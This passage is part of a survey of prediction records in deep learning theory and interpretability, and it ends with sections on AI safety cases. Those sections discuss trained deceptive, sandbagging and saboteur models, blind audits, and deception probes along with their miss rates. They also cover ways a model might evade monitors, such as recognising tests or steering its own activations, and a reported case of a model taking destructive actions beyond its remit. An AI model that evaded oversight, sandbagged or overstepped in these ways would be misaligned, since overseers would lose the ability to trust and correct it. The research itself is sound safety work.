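Here a(…) is the average activation vector over an answer, and v is the persona vector scaled to length 1. If the dataset's answers lie further along the flattery direction than the model's own, training on them should make the model flatter people more. Subtracting the activations for the model's own answers removes the effect of the questions, since a question about a cruel dictator might produce activations associated with cruelty whatever the answer.

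Chen and colleagues tested this for malice, flattery and a tendency to make up facts, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Datasets with higher scores produced larger changes in the trait. Training on the highest-scoring examples from real conversations also strengthened the trait, even after another language model had removed the examples that openly showed it.

The score uses nothing from the training run, so it can be used as a forecast. It predicts the direction of the change and which datasets will cause the most change, but predicting the amount requires results from completed runs. The researchers designed many of the datasets to produce these traits or to contain obvious errors, so the datasets probably differed more than those a developer would normally see. The method also can't predict a change in a trait that nobody has defined.

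### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

All these studies tested their own methods, mostly on behaviour the researchers could already observe. A 2026 competition, proposed in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), uses hidden test problems instead. It builds on the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest for AI systems that solve olympiad-level problems.

A model may solve such a problem by sound reasoning, or by a shortcut that happens to work for those particular numbers. Contestants receive a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still be right on most of the changed versions. Mathematicians produce these versions by turning each problem into a template with a program that computes the answer. In one geometry problem, the side lengths of a triangle become variables.

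The plan was to use 150 problems for developing methods and 30 for the test, half of them never published online. With at least eight models, that gives about 1,200 development cases and 240 test cases. Even if the 240 test cases were independent, an accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The cases share only 30 problems, so the true margin is probably larger, and the test may not distinguish between methods of similar quality.

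Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple methods on a sample of problems with one 8-billion-parameter model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe on the model's activations reached 58%, with a spread of 7.5 percentage points between test runs, so its advantage over guessing is small and uncertain. A classifier based on signs of the model's confidence while it reasoned reached 69%, with a spread of about 10 points.

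The proposal also reports that changed versions of problems can mislead leading models, including GPT 5.2. It predates the contest, so it contains no contestants' results. It scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026 and a workshop for later that month. The rules let contestants use a model's weights and activations, but also its output probabilities and other information available without looking inside. A high winning score would therefore be evidence for the value of studying internals only if the winning method used them and outperformed methods that didn't.

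## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Most of the nine explanations led to several claims, and these often had different outcomes.

| Case | When people stated it | What it specified | Where it came from | What held | What failed or had to shrink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of large models | Before training. Marin posted its forecasts publicly | A number | Fitted curve | Final losses, within 1% in Marin's first three tests | The 2020 advice on model size |
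| Abilities of large models | Before training ended, or as a published trend | A number | Fitted curve | Most of GPT-4's programming forecast | Smooth trends on most tasks; the growth rate of time horizons |
| Learning rates (μP) | In a 2022 paper that others tested later | An exponent | Mechanism | The 1/n rule, approximately | The claim that no other setup transfers; the account of later training |
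| Implicit bias | In papers that others tested later | An exact solution, or a direction | Theorems and observed patterns | Maximum margin for linear classifiers | The smallest nuclear norm; flatness as a general guide |
| Grokking | In the same paper as the results | A direction | Mechanism | Ungrokking, whatever the weight decay | Semi-grokking as a stable outcome; a single critical size |
| Induction heads | In the same paper as the results | A direction | Mechanism | In-context learning in redesigned one-layer models | The heads as the main cause of few-shot learning in larger models |
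| Othello board | Before a witness, with no public record | Existence | General hypothesis | A linear representation of the board | The idea that networks store every feature linearly |
| Sparse autoencoders | In papers, some of which others tested later | Existence, then a direction | Mechanism | Some interpretable features | An advantage over simpler tools; the same features in every run |
| Behaviour on new inputs | Mostly in the same paper as the results | A direction, or right or wrong | Mechanism | The "@@" failure; many forecasts of wrong answers | A consistent advantage over the model's own confidence |

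Marin's loss forecasts are the best documented, because anyone could read them before the runs finished, but they came from fitted curves. Two of the more theoretical claims, μP's exponent and the nuclear-norm conjecture, were precise, and outside researchers tested both. The exponent was nearly right, and the conjecture was wrong.

### Averages and particular behaviours

Researchers have predicted averages better than particular behaviours. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* notes that the quantities that follow laws most closely in deep learning are typically aggregates over many weights and examples. Part of the reason is that averaging over more samples reduces random variation. If the loss on a single token has a standard deviation of 3, the average loss over a million independent tokens has a standard deviation of 0.003. The score on a test of 100 questions, at 50%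 accuracy, has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of smooth and noisy quantities. Forecasters saw the first 20% of a training run, along with its settings and code, and predicted the rest of the curve. A score of 1 meant a perfect forecast, and 0 meant one no better than repeating the last value. On loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting method 0.62. On reward curves from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its outputs, the best of each scored 0.43 and 0.13. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

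Implicit bias fits this pattern worst. Sharpness summarises how the loss responds to changes in all of a network's weights, but it does not reliably predict performance on new data. Researchers predicted the "@@" failure, a very specific behaviour, from a mechanism.

### Existence and scope

Researchers have often found the structures they predicted, then had to narrow their claims about how much those structures explain. One good example can show that a structure exists, but a claim about how much it explains has to hold in many settings. If a mechanism has a 90% chance of working as claimed in each of ten independent settings, it has only a 35% chance of doing so in all ten. Nguyen observes that predictions in deep learning typically apply only within closely related settings, whereas the gravity that acts on the Earth's surface also keeps the Moon in orbit.

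Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) found this kind of gap between locating a mechanism and controlling it in a registered study, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*. They examined mathematical solutions in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but gets the rest of the arithmetic right. In all five models they examined closely, the decision about the sign mostly came in the last quarter of the network. They then tried to reverse wrong signs by subtracting a "sign" direction from the activations. On calculus problems, this reversed 13 of 14 held-out errors in which Llama 3.3 70B had wrongly written a minus. It reversed almost none in Phi-4, although the responsible layers were just as easy to locate. Phi-4 writes the sign redundantly across about 15 layers, and its preference for the sign it chose is several times stronger than Llama's.

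μP is the main exception to this pattern. Its learning-rate rule worked over a very wide range of model sizes, and good transfer turned out to be possible even in a setup where the theory had ruled it out. What had to shrink was the explanation of why the rule works.

### Small and large models

Explanations of small, controlled networks have a better record than explanations of large ones. Researchers can train hundreds of small networks, change one thing at a time, and often choose tasks whose solution they already know. Biderman and colleagues complain that most studies of circuits look at a single model, so researchers typically don't know whether a circuit in the smallest version of GPT-2 also exists in the next size up. The evidence from large models may therefore be weak because researchers have done too little testing.

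In loss forecasting, though, Kaplan's team drew the wrong conclusion from small models about how to divide compute between model size and data. Small models can also be hard to understand. Wu and colleagues could explain only about half of their small networks for combining card shuffles.

### Fitted trends and derived numbers

Fitted curves have usually predicted numbers more accurately than theories have. Theorists have derived good exponents for the loss on two collections of text, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* acknowledges that no framework can yet do this robustly across realistic settings.

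*Natural Ungrokking* gives an unusually complete record of which kinds of prediction held. The study followed a small language model that learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", then went back to "he" later in the same training run. The researchers predicted that replacing the evidence for the rule in the training text with counter-evidence would destroy the rule, and all three of the predictions about this that they could score were right. They also correctly predicted that the rule would collapse further in smaller Pythia models than in larger ones. A prediction about the exact size of an effect narrowly failed. Both predictions from their theory of how common the evidence must be for a rule to survive also failed. Some predictions about the direction of an effect were wrong too, because adding evidence back did not restore the rule.

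The time-horizon prediction was the least accurate of these cases. METR's fitted trend was too low by a factor of three to four after 21 months, while μP's derived exponent stayed roughly right as networks became 64 times wider.

All four patterns are themselves accommodation, since they were found in a list of known outcomes, where anyone can find regularities. They would be more convincing if they also held in cases not used to find them.

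### Why nobody can calculate a success rate

Published papers are a biased sample, so they are a poor guide to what share of predictions about deep learning come true. Suppose researchers make 100 predictions and 40 are right. If they publish 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures, readers see 36 successes and 12 failures, an apparent success rate of 75%.

*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) calls publication bias a key issue in both machine learning and psychology. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* attributes it partly to researchers who are reluctant to report negative results and partly to journals that prefer positive ones, and says the two effects are hard to separate. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has hosted a workshop for unexpected negative results, but *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that reporting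 them should become normal practice.

The nine cases are an even more selective sample, because people know about them for a prediction that succeeded memorably, as with ungrokking, or failed in a way that taught something, as with the nuclear norm.

Registered studies avoid some of these problems, but their results vary too much to give a meaningful average. At the low end, Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* tested 15 hypotheses about small recurrent networks against thresholds fixed in advance and rejected 13.

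| Study | Registered claims | Held | Failed | Mixed or not scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 29 | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| LawKAN | 130 | 83 | 29 | 18 |
| *Natural Ungrokking* | 42 | 22 | 12 | 8 |
| Bugaud | 15 | 2 | 13 | 0 |

These rates depend on how hard the predictions were, and researchers can raise them by registering easy checks. The most important predictions may also do worse than the rest. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* registered 81 predictions, and two of its three headline predictions were wrong. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of a geometric property of sparse-autoencoder features, found the opposite of the prediction it set out to support.

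### How well people guess without a theory

A correct prediction is less impressive if well-informed people would have guessed the same result. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, which of two competing ideas from conference papers had done better on the papers' benchmarks. The majority vote was right for 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as tossing a coin. Picking the best expert on each topic with hindsight raised accuracy to only 60%.

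With 45 pairs, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the experts may be somewhat better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and had access to older papers scored 64.4% on the same pairs and 77% on the full set of 1,585. Without that training, the leading language models of the time did no better than chance.

Newer models do better, though on a different task. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models how much a proposed change to a machine-learning program would improve or worsen its score. Over 269 changes, the models got the direction right 69% to 82% of the time. They were worse at predicting the size of the effect. The best model was Claude Opus 5.5, whose predictions explained about half of the variation, and when a change had a large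 effect, the model typically predicted only about 60% of that effect. Half the changes came from prompts that asked for a worse score, which may have made the direction easier to guess than in ordinary research, where people mostly propose improvements.

Zhao and colleagues found that two language models could use a description of a code change to predict which of two training runs would do better. The models were right for all 36 pairs, although the change took effect only after the part of the run they were given. Picking whichever run was ahead at that point was right 46% of the time.

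These results affect how much credit a directional prediction deserves. If an explanation gives an outcome a 90% chance and people without the explanation would give it 82%, a success multiplies the odds in favour of the explanation by only 1.1. The multiplier would be 1.8 if those people had given the outcome a 50% chance.

None of these studies covers phenomena like those in the nine cases, such as ungrokking. A few cases do have a rival expectation to compare with the prediction. Wattenberg expected the Othello representation to be nonlinear, and the 2020 scaling advice implied that Chinchilla would perform worse than Gopher. For most of the others, readers have to guess how surprising the result would have been. Researchers could measure this with little effort by describing an experiment to colleagues and language models and collecting their forecasts before announcing the result.

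### The case for a "learning mechanics"

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and colleagues, sets out the optimists' case. It cites five kinds of evidence that a theory is emerging:

- simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly;
- limits such as infinite width;
- simple laws such as scaling laws;
- a better understanding of training settings;
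- similarities between networks trained in different ways.

Simon and colleagues expect this work to grow into a "learning mechanics" that predicts aggregate quantities from the process of training.

One example concerns sharpness, here the largest curvature of the loss. If the loss near a minimum is ½hx², where h is the curvature, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηh)x. When h is above 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. For example, with η = 0.02 the limit is 100, and at h = 110 each step multiplies x by −1.2. When typical networks are trained on the whole dataset at every step, sharpness rises to about 2/η and then stays there. Researchers noticed this first and explained later why training doesn't diverge, so the explanation began as accommodation. But newer versions of the theory predict the path of the weights quantitatively,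 and these predictions closely match experiments.

Simon and colleagues respond to the objection that decades of work have produced no theory by saying that deep learning's practical success is recent and has given theorists many new phenomena to measure. They accept that explaining large language models will take a long time, but argue that partial theories are already useful. One of their main assumptions is that real networks are rough approximations to infinite ones. They say this would be false if being finite gave networks some general benefit that they could not get any other way.

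*Quick Paper Review*, an online response by the sceptic who wrote *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, objects that this research has mostly explained results people already knew. The reviewer treats μP as the notable exception, but argues that engineers could have found its rules by experiment or from toy models. Engineers had also told the reviewer that academic theories of this kind were not useful in practice for language models. Learning mechanics also doesn't try to work out which algorithm a particular network has learned.

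One commenter on the review suggested instead that if sophisticated theories of training still explain so little about the leading models, the missing explanation may lie in the structure of the training data. The reviewer answered that the random-label experiments of 2016 had already shown that a theory must account for what a network is trained to learn, and questioned whether an adequate explanation has to exist. The reviewer also considered the toy models of superposition more productive than all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading AI company uses tools derived from them.

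The nine cases support the sceptics on one important point, because the successful predictions about ungrokking, induction heads, the Othello board and "@@" all came from ideas about circuits and features inside networks, which researchers in learning mechanics mostly leave to others. μP is the only clear example from learning mechanics of a precise prediction that outsiders later tested in large models.

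### Ways to improve the record, and their costs

The simplest remedy is to register predictions. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) presents the argument that researchers should register confirmatory studies, which test a hypothesis, but not exploratory ones, which look for hypotheses to test later. It also notes that language-processing experiments are easier and much faster to run than clinical trials, where registration is common. A researcher could therefore easily run an experiment privately and register the prediction afterwards. A registry can prove when a prediction was filed, but not that the experiment hadn't already been run, unless the prediction is about a model that doesn't exist yet.

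Registered reports, which psychologists already use, also deal with publication bias. Reviewers judge the question and methods before the experiment, and the journal publishes the paper whatever the result. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* argues that early feedback should appeal to machine-learning researchers because computing is expensive. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* proposes a similar system but concedes that it would not suit every paper, mostly because good reviewers are scarce.

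Bugaud proposes a stricter procedure called Predict–Intervene–Validate, which has three stages.

1. Derive a prediction from the mechanism, register it, and only then generate the test data, using models that played no part in developing the idea.
2. Intervene on the mechanism, with controls, and check that stronger interventions have larger effects.
3. Test whether the claim still holds in a different setting, without adjusting anything.

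Bugaud tried this on a mechanism in small recurrent networks. In the blind test on 300 new networks, the prediction scored 0.97, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect prediction would score 1. All 393 interventions broke the mechanism as expected, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

Procedures like this are practical for small models. In *Natural Ungrokking*, training a model with 11.5 million parameters took about 0.43 hours on one graphics processor, so 300 such models would take about 130 hours. The whole study used about 36 hours of training, including 8 on models that the researchers set aside, unexamined, for a later replication. But Marin's largest model took about three months to train, and hundreds of runs like that would be infeasible for a blind test.

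*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers a way to make claims about a single model more reliable. Researchers sample inputs and interventions at random, score how well the explanation predicts each result, and estimate the average score with a margin of error. They can check the results as they go and stop early without invalidating that margin. For yes-or-no scores, the ordinary formula requires about 1,100 interventions for a margin of 3 percentage points, and allowing early stopping increases that number. The estimate applies only to the kinds of input and intervention sampled.

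*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) makes the least demanding proposal, which requires only clearer writing. Researchers would state in the abstract whether they claim that a mechanism causes a behaviour or only accompanies it. They would also list the assumptions behind any causal claim and give, for each assumption, a test, an analysis of what happens if it is wrong, or a finding that would count against it.

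For large models, researchers could make predictions about training runs that will happen anyway, as Marin does with its loss forecasts. Before such a run, they could publish which circuits they expect the model to form and how they expect it to respond to particular interventions, then test those predictions on the trained model. They would only have to pay for the analysis.

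## What safety arguments ask of interpretability

Before a developer releases a powerful model, a board or regulator may want a written argument, backed by evidence, that the model will not cause a particular harm. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation call such a document a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the usual process, in which the developer writes the case, a third party reviews it, and decision-makers use it. Some proposed safety cases for AI rely on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. A model that had learned to deceive its developers might behave well in every test, so researchers hope to find signs of deception in its activations.

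The simplest argument of this kind has four steps.

1. If a model has the dangerous property, the method will detect it.
2. The method detected nothing in this model.
3. So this model probably lacks the property.
4. It will also lack the property in deployment.

Only the second step reports an observation. The claim that the method would have detected the property is a prediction, because researchers have only been able to check the method on other models. The claim about deployment is also a prediction, because it covers inputs nobody has tried and, if the developer continues training, later versions of the model. The third step is an inference whose strength depends on how often the method misses the property.

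### Anthropic's sketch

*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Grosse, 2024) works through this kind of argument for Anthropic. ASL-4 is a tier in the company's safety policy for models more dangerous than any it had released at the time. One of the sketches relies on interpretability. Researchers would use sparse autoencoders or a similar method to find features connected with deception and harmful plans, then monitor those features while people use the model. If a feature of high concern, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, became active more than a handful of times, Anthropic would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one.

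The sketch's central claim is that the model could not sabotage the company or undermine its oversight without triggering this monitoring. Ablation would provide much of the evidence. If removing a feature stops a test model from misbehaving, that model needed the feature. But another model might misbehave using unlabelled features, and sparse autoencoders have missed most of the known features in some tests.

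It is also unclear how researchers would find the features. Goldowsky-Dill points out in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* that a feature of high concern must almost never be active in normal use, or Anthropic would have to withdraw the model immediately. But a sparse autoencoder generally learns only features that are active in its training data. Researchers would have to use unusual data, such as transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model didn't write, and hope that the features work the same way in deployment. Lying is easier to study, because a model can lie harmlessly while playing a dishonest car salesman. In a reply, a defender of the sketch agreed that finding features of high concern was an open problem and suggested combining features, for example by ignoring signs of harmful intent when the model attributes the thoughts to a fictional character.

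The sketch also assumes that a model could not work out how to control its activations to avoid detection. Grosse notes that a real safety case would have to justify this assumption, and that nobody has a clear idea of how to do so. One commenter proposed asking Claude for a travel guide to San Francisco that activates its Golden Gate Bridge feature as little as possible, then checking whether larger models do better.

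Grosse proposes validating the whole method through contests in which one team trains a misaligned model to escape detection and another team tries to catch it. Grosse writes that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds".

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a share p of models have the dangerous property. The method flags a share d of those models, and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. The chance that an unflagged model has the property is

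p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous. A method that wrongly flags 10% of the safe models passes 810 of the 900. If it catches 75% of the dangerous models, it also passes the other 25, so a model that passes has a 25 in 835 chance of being dangerous, or about 3%. If it catches only 30%, it passes 70 dangerous models, and the chance is about 8%.

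| Dangerous models caught | Chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 75% | 3.0% |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

A method that flags dangerous models no more often than safe ones leaves the risk at its initial 10%. To reduce the risk to 0.1%, the method would have to catch about 99.2% of dangerous models. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing the method on about 370 dangerous models without a miss.

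An alarm from a mediocre method can still be a good reason to investigate further. If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a method with a 75% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate flags 75 dangerous models and 90 safe ones. An alarm therefore raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 45%.

The starting figure of 10% is itself a guess, because nobody knows how often training produces deceptive models.

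### Why researchers build their own test cases

To measure a detection rate, researchers need models they know are dangerous. Nobody has a collection of models that became deceptive during ordinary training, so researchers train models to be deceptive and call them model organisms. Applying the measured rate to a real model assumes that one that became deceptive during ordinary training would be about as easy to catch.

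Models trained to misbehave could be either easier or harder to audit than models whose bad behaviour developed naturally. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) warns that this kind of training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, which may make the model easier to audit than one whose bad behaviour developed more diffusely. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model trained directly to misbehave doesn't need to reason about it in writing, so auditors lose a clue that a naturally deceptive model might give them.

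Some of the models used to test lie detectors may not be lying. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models trained to lie often don't believe what they deny, so a lie detector that doesn't flag such a model hasn't necessarily failed.

### Blind audits

In a blind audit, the auditors give their verdicts before anyone tells them what is wrong with the model. The verdicts are therefore predictions made in advance, and the people running the test can confirm that they were.

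In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective, to exploit flaws in the system that scores a model's answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

This was a success, but it doesn't show how much the weights helped, because the successful teams also had the training data. All four teams examined the same model, so the 75% success rate doesn't tell us how often audits catch dangerous models. The test included no harmless models, so it provides no false-alarm rate. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from 2025, reports that an AI agent could uncover a planted goal too, and that Anthropic was using such agents to help audit Claude 4.

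Taylor and colleagues' test at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) included both harmless models and sandbaggers, which hide their abilities during evaluations. A red team trained five models, two of them sandbaggers, and could give any of them odd but harmless habits. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers, using transcripts, prompts and probes. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three harmless models.

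In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It caught the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. Deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tasks and did better than methods based on behaviour alone, but they also gave false alarms on harmless models. The team found the probe results hard to calibrate and therefore hard to trust.

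Briefly training each model on one correct answer was the most useful method. It restored the full abilities of both sandbaggers but sometimes improved harmless models too, so it is better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. The results can't give a general detection rate because the red team was trying hard to win and the test covered only a few models.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lightweight version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it, and added two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with the models. A human auditor then had two hours to review the results, and classified all five models correctly. The agent's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs,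 because the evidence was in only a few of the thousands of conversations.

This audit examined the models' behaviour, not their activations, so it doesn't support claims about interpretability. It also provides little evidence about models that hide their sabotage. Even for models that sabotage openly, catching three out of three is weak evidence of a high detection rate, since a method that catches only 37% of such models would catch three in a row about 5% of the time.

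*AuditBench* covers far more models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, and combined each of these with two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

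The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools had another AI system write many varied prompts, without using the model's internals, and the best of these raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that used internals helped with one type of model, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. Steering models towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

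Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, with some exceptions. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without them and 8 of 16 with them. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with two of the tools that generate prompts. Sometimes the agent didn't use relevant evidence from the autoencoder. On a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model, and a more capable agent might have done better with the same tools.

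Across tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. With the 10% prior and 10% false-alarm rate used above, a clean result would leave a risk of about 6% at the higher success rate and 9% at the lower one. Even these estimates may be optimistic, because every model in the benchmark had something to find, and the agent had that information and ten guesses, while a real auditor must also decide whether there is anything to find.

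### Probes for deception

Audits examine a model before release, but a probe can also check each answer as the model writes it, with almost no extra computation. In 2024 Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect when models with a planted trigger were about to behave dangerously. For a safety case, such probes must also work on kinds of lies that weren't in their training data.

Al Zami and colleagues tested this using Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. An answer counts as a lie if the model contradicts what it consistently says when it has no reason to lie. In the hardest set, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although researchers have shown that it knows. On this set, the benchmark's standard probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.12, compared with the 0.5 expected from guessing, which means it mostly rated honest answers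 as more deceptive than lies.

A probe at the model's middle layer ranked these answers well, but it flagged none of the lies when Al Zami and colleagues set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

They also tried a method that needs no labelled lies. They built a direction for deception in the same way as a persona vector, from the model playing deceptive and honest characters. When they added characters who falsely deny knowing things, this direction transferred better than probes trained on a single dataset for three of the four models, but it failed on the fourth, Qwen.

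On lies about knowledge, though, such directions mostly detected the wording of the reply. Nearly all the lies in the hardest set denied knowledge, so a rule that checks only for such a denial scores 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers from Llama that all used the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." On these replies, the role-play directions did no better than random directions could.

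Another direction, based on the difference between questions the model can answer and questions nobody can, separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, did so narrowly on a third, and failed on the fourth. The researchers rebuilt it for Llama with new questions, and it met all 11 criteria they had set before evaluating it. That is good evidence for a signal of knowledge in Llama, but the failure on another model is a reason to retest the method on each new one. When the researchers set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught half the lies on any model.

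*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports better scores on eight models with hidden goals, using a follow-up question about whether the model had responded truthfully. On these models, reading the activations was hardly better at detecting lies than asking the model. The median score was 0.91 for the main probe, 0.94 for an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and 0.91 for the models' own answers to the follow-up question. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers, the probe caught 40% of lies, the oracle 43% and the models' own answers 39%.

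An overall score of 0.91 is consistent with catching only 40% of lies. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, it implies catching about 44% at that threshold. The overall score looks much better because it averages over all thresholds, including ones with too many false alarms to be practical.

False alarms would also make it hard to follow Grosse's rule of withdrawing a model after a handful of activations. Over a million honest answers, a 2% false-alarm rate produces 20,000 alarms. A monitor for that rule would need a false-alarm rate thousands of times lower.

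Repeated lies give a probe more chances to detect deception. If it had a 40% chance of catching each lie, independently of the others, it would catch at least one of ten lies 99% of the time. But misses tend to cluster. In *Telling FIBS*, all four types of probe scored only 0.60 to 0.64 on the same model, which hid its mathematical ability. A probe that hardly responds to one kind of deception could miss all ten lies of that kind.

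A probe may fail even when the model's activations contain the information it needs. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, studied the main directions along which Llama-3.1-8B's activations vary. Probes restricted to a few well-chosen directions detected new kinds of deception almost as well as probes trained on those kinds. The main difficulty is choosing the directions. When a language model chose them by reading examples, the resulting probe closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best possible one on reports of insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging.

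*Did you lie?* (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 trained models whose beliefs the researchers had checked. Al Zami and colleagues report that detectors based on activations did much worse on these models, while an AI judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well. The judge had an advantage because the models reasoned openly about their hidden behaviour. The researchers did not test models trained to beat the detector, but they consider doing so an important next step.

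### How much weight developers give to internal evidence

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its deployed models would sabotage its work. Anthropic had not completed an argument of this kind before and knew of none from other leading developers. The report, which METR reviewed externally, concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk* points out that the report used no interpretability.

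*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes an analysis that took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. Bowman, who was also the human auditor in the saboteur test, concluded that the standard plan for a safety case did not suit current models. That plan is to argue that the model can't do the harm, has no tendency to do it, or couldn't do it without being caught.

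Interpretability has since gained a modest place in Anthropic's reports. A risk report from early 2026 lists Anthropic's interpretability investigations as "exploratory", alongside exercises with model organisms. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, also weighs experience with earlier models, monitoring during training, and limits on the model's ability to keep secrets or reason without writing its thoughts down.

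A model might behave well in tests because it recognises them as tests, so it could behave differently in deployment. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, describes how Anthropic looked for signs of this recognition in the model's activations, even when the model didn't mention it, then suppressed those signs to see whether the behaviour changed. Testing by intervention doesn't require a complete list of the model's features, but it can miss the problem if the model also represents being tested in some other way.

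According to the June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

A finding like this requires less of interpretability than a finding that nothing is wrong. The researchers had already seen the bad behaviour and used the activations to help explain it. They have to be right about what a few features mean, but they don't need to have found every feature that matters.

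Outsiders can rarely repeat these analyses because they don't have the weights. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, reviews how transparent and verifiable that system card is and compares it with others from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

UK AISI distinguishes using interpretability only to detect misalignment from also using it to remove misalignment. Combining the two is risky because if developers train a model until a detector stops raising alarms, the model may have lost the dangerous property or may only have stopped triggering the detector. Grosse's precautions for all three sketches therefore include not training against the measurements that the safety case relies on.

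### The disagreement about relying on it

In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he wanted the equivalent of a highly accurate MRI scan for AI models, and that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track. But AI was advancing faster than interpretability, so he urged researchers to hurry. The essay set Anthropic the goal of interpretability that can reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The *AuditBench* results fall far short of that goal, although researchers planted the problems in that test and another year of progress could improve the results.

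The strongest reason to pursue the goal is a serious weakness in the alternatives. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers can't trust evaluations unless they can detect deception, and that monitoring outputs alone has structural limits. A sufficiently capable deceiver could make its outputs look exactly like an honest model's.

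Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and the Othello board, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. Current methods contain errors, and researchers can't tell whether the part of a model they don't understand is harmless, so failing to find deception is weak evidence that it is absent. Nanda also thinks behavioural tests will be unreliable against a capable deceiver, and recommends interpretability as one layer of protection among several.

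Adding a detection method helps more when it catches dangerous models that the others miss. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and two methods each catch half of those and wrongly flag 10% of safe models. If their errors are independent and a flag from either method counts, together they catch 75% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 19% of safe ones. A model that passes both then has about a 3.3% chance of being dangerous, compared with 5.8% if only one method is used. If both methods always miss the same models, the second catches no additional dangerous ones. Researchers could measure this overlap on model organisms.

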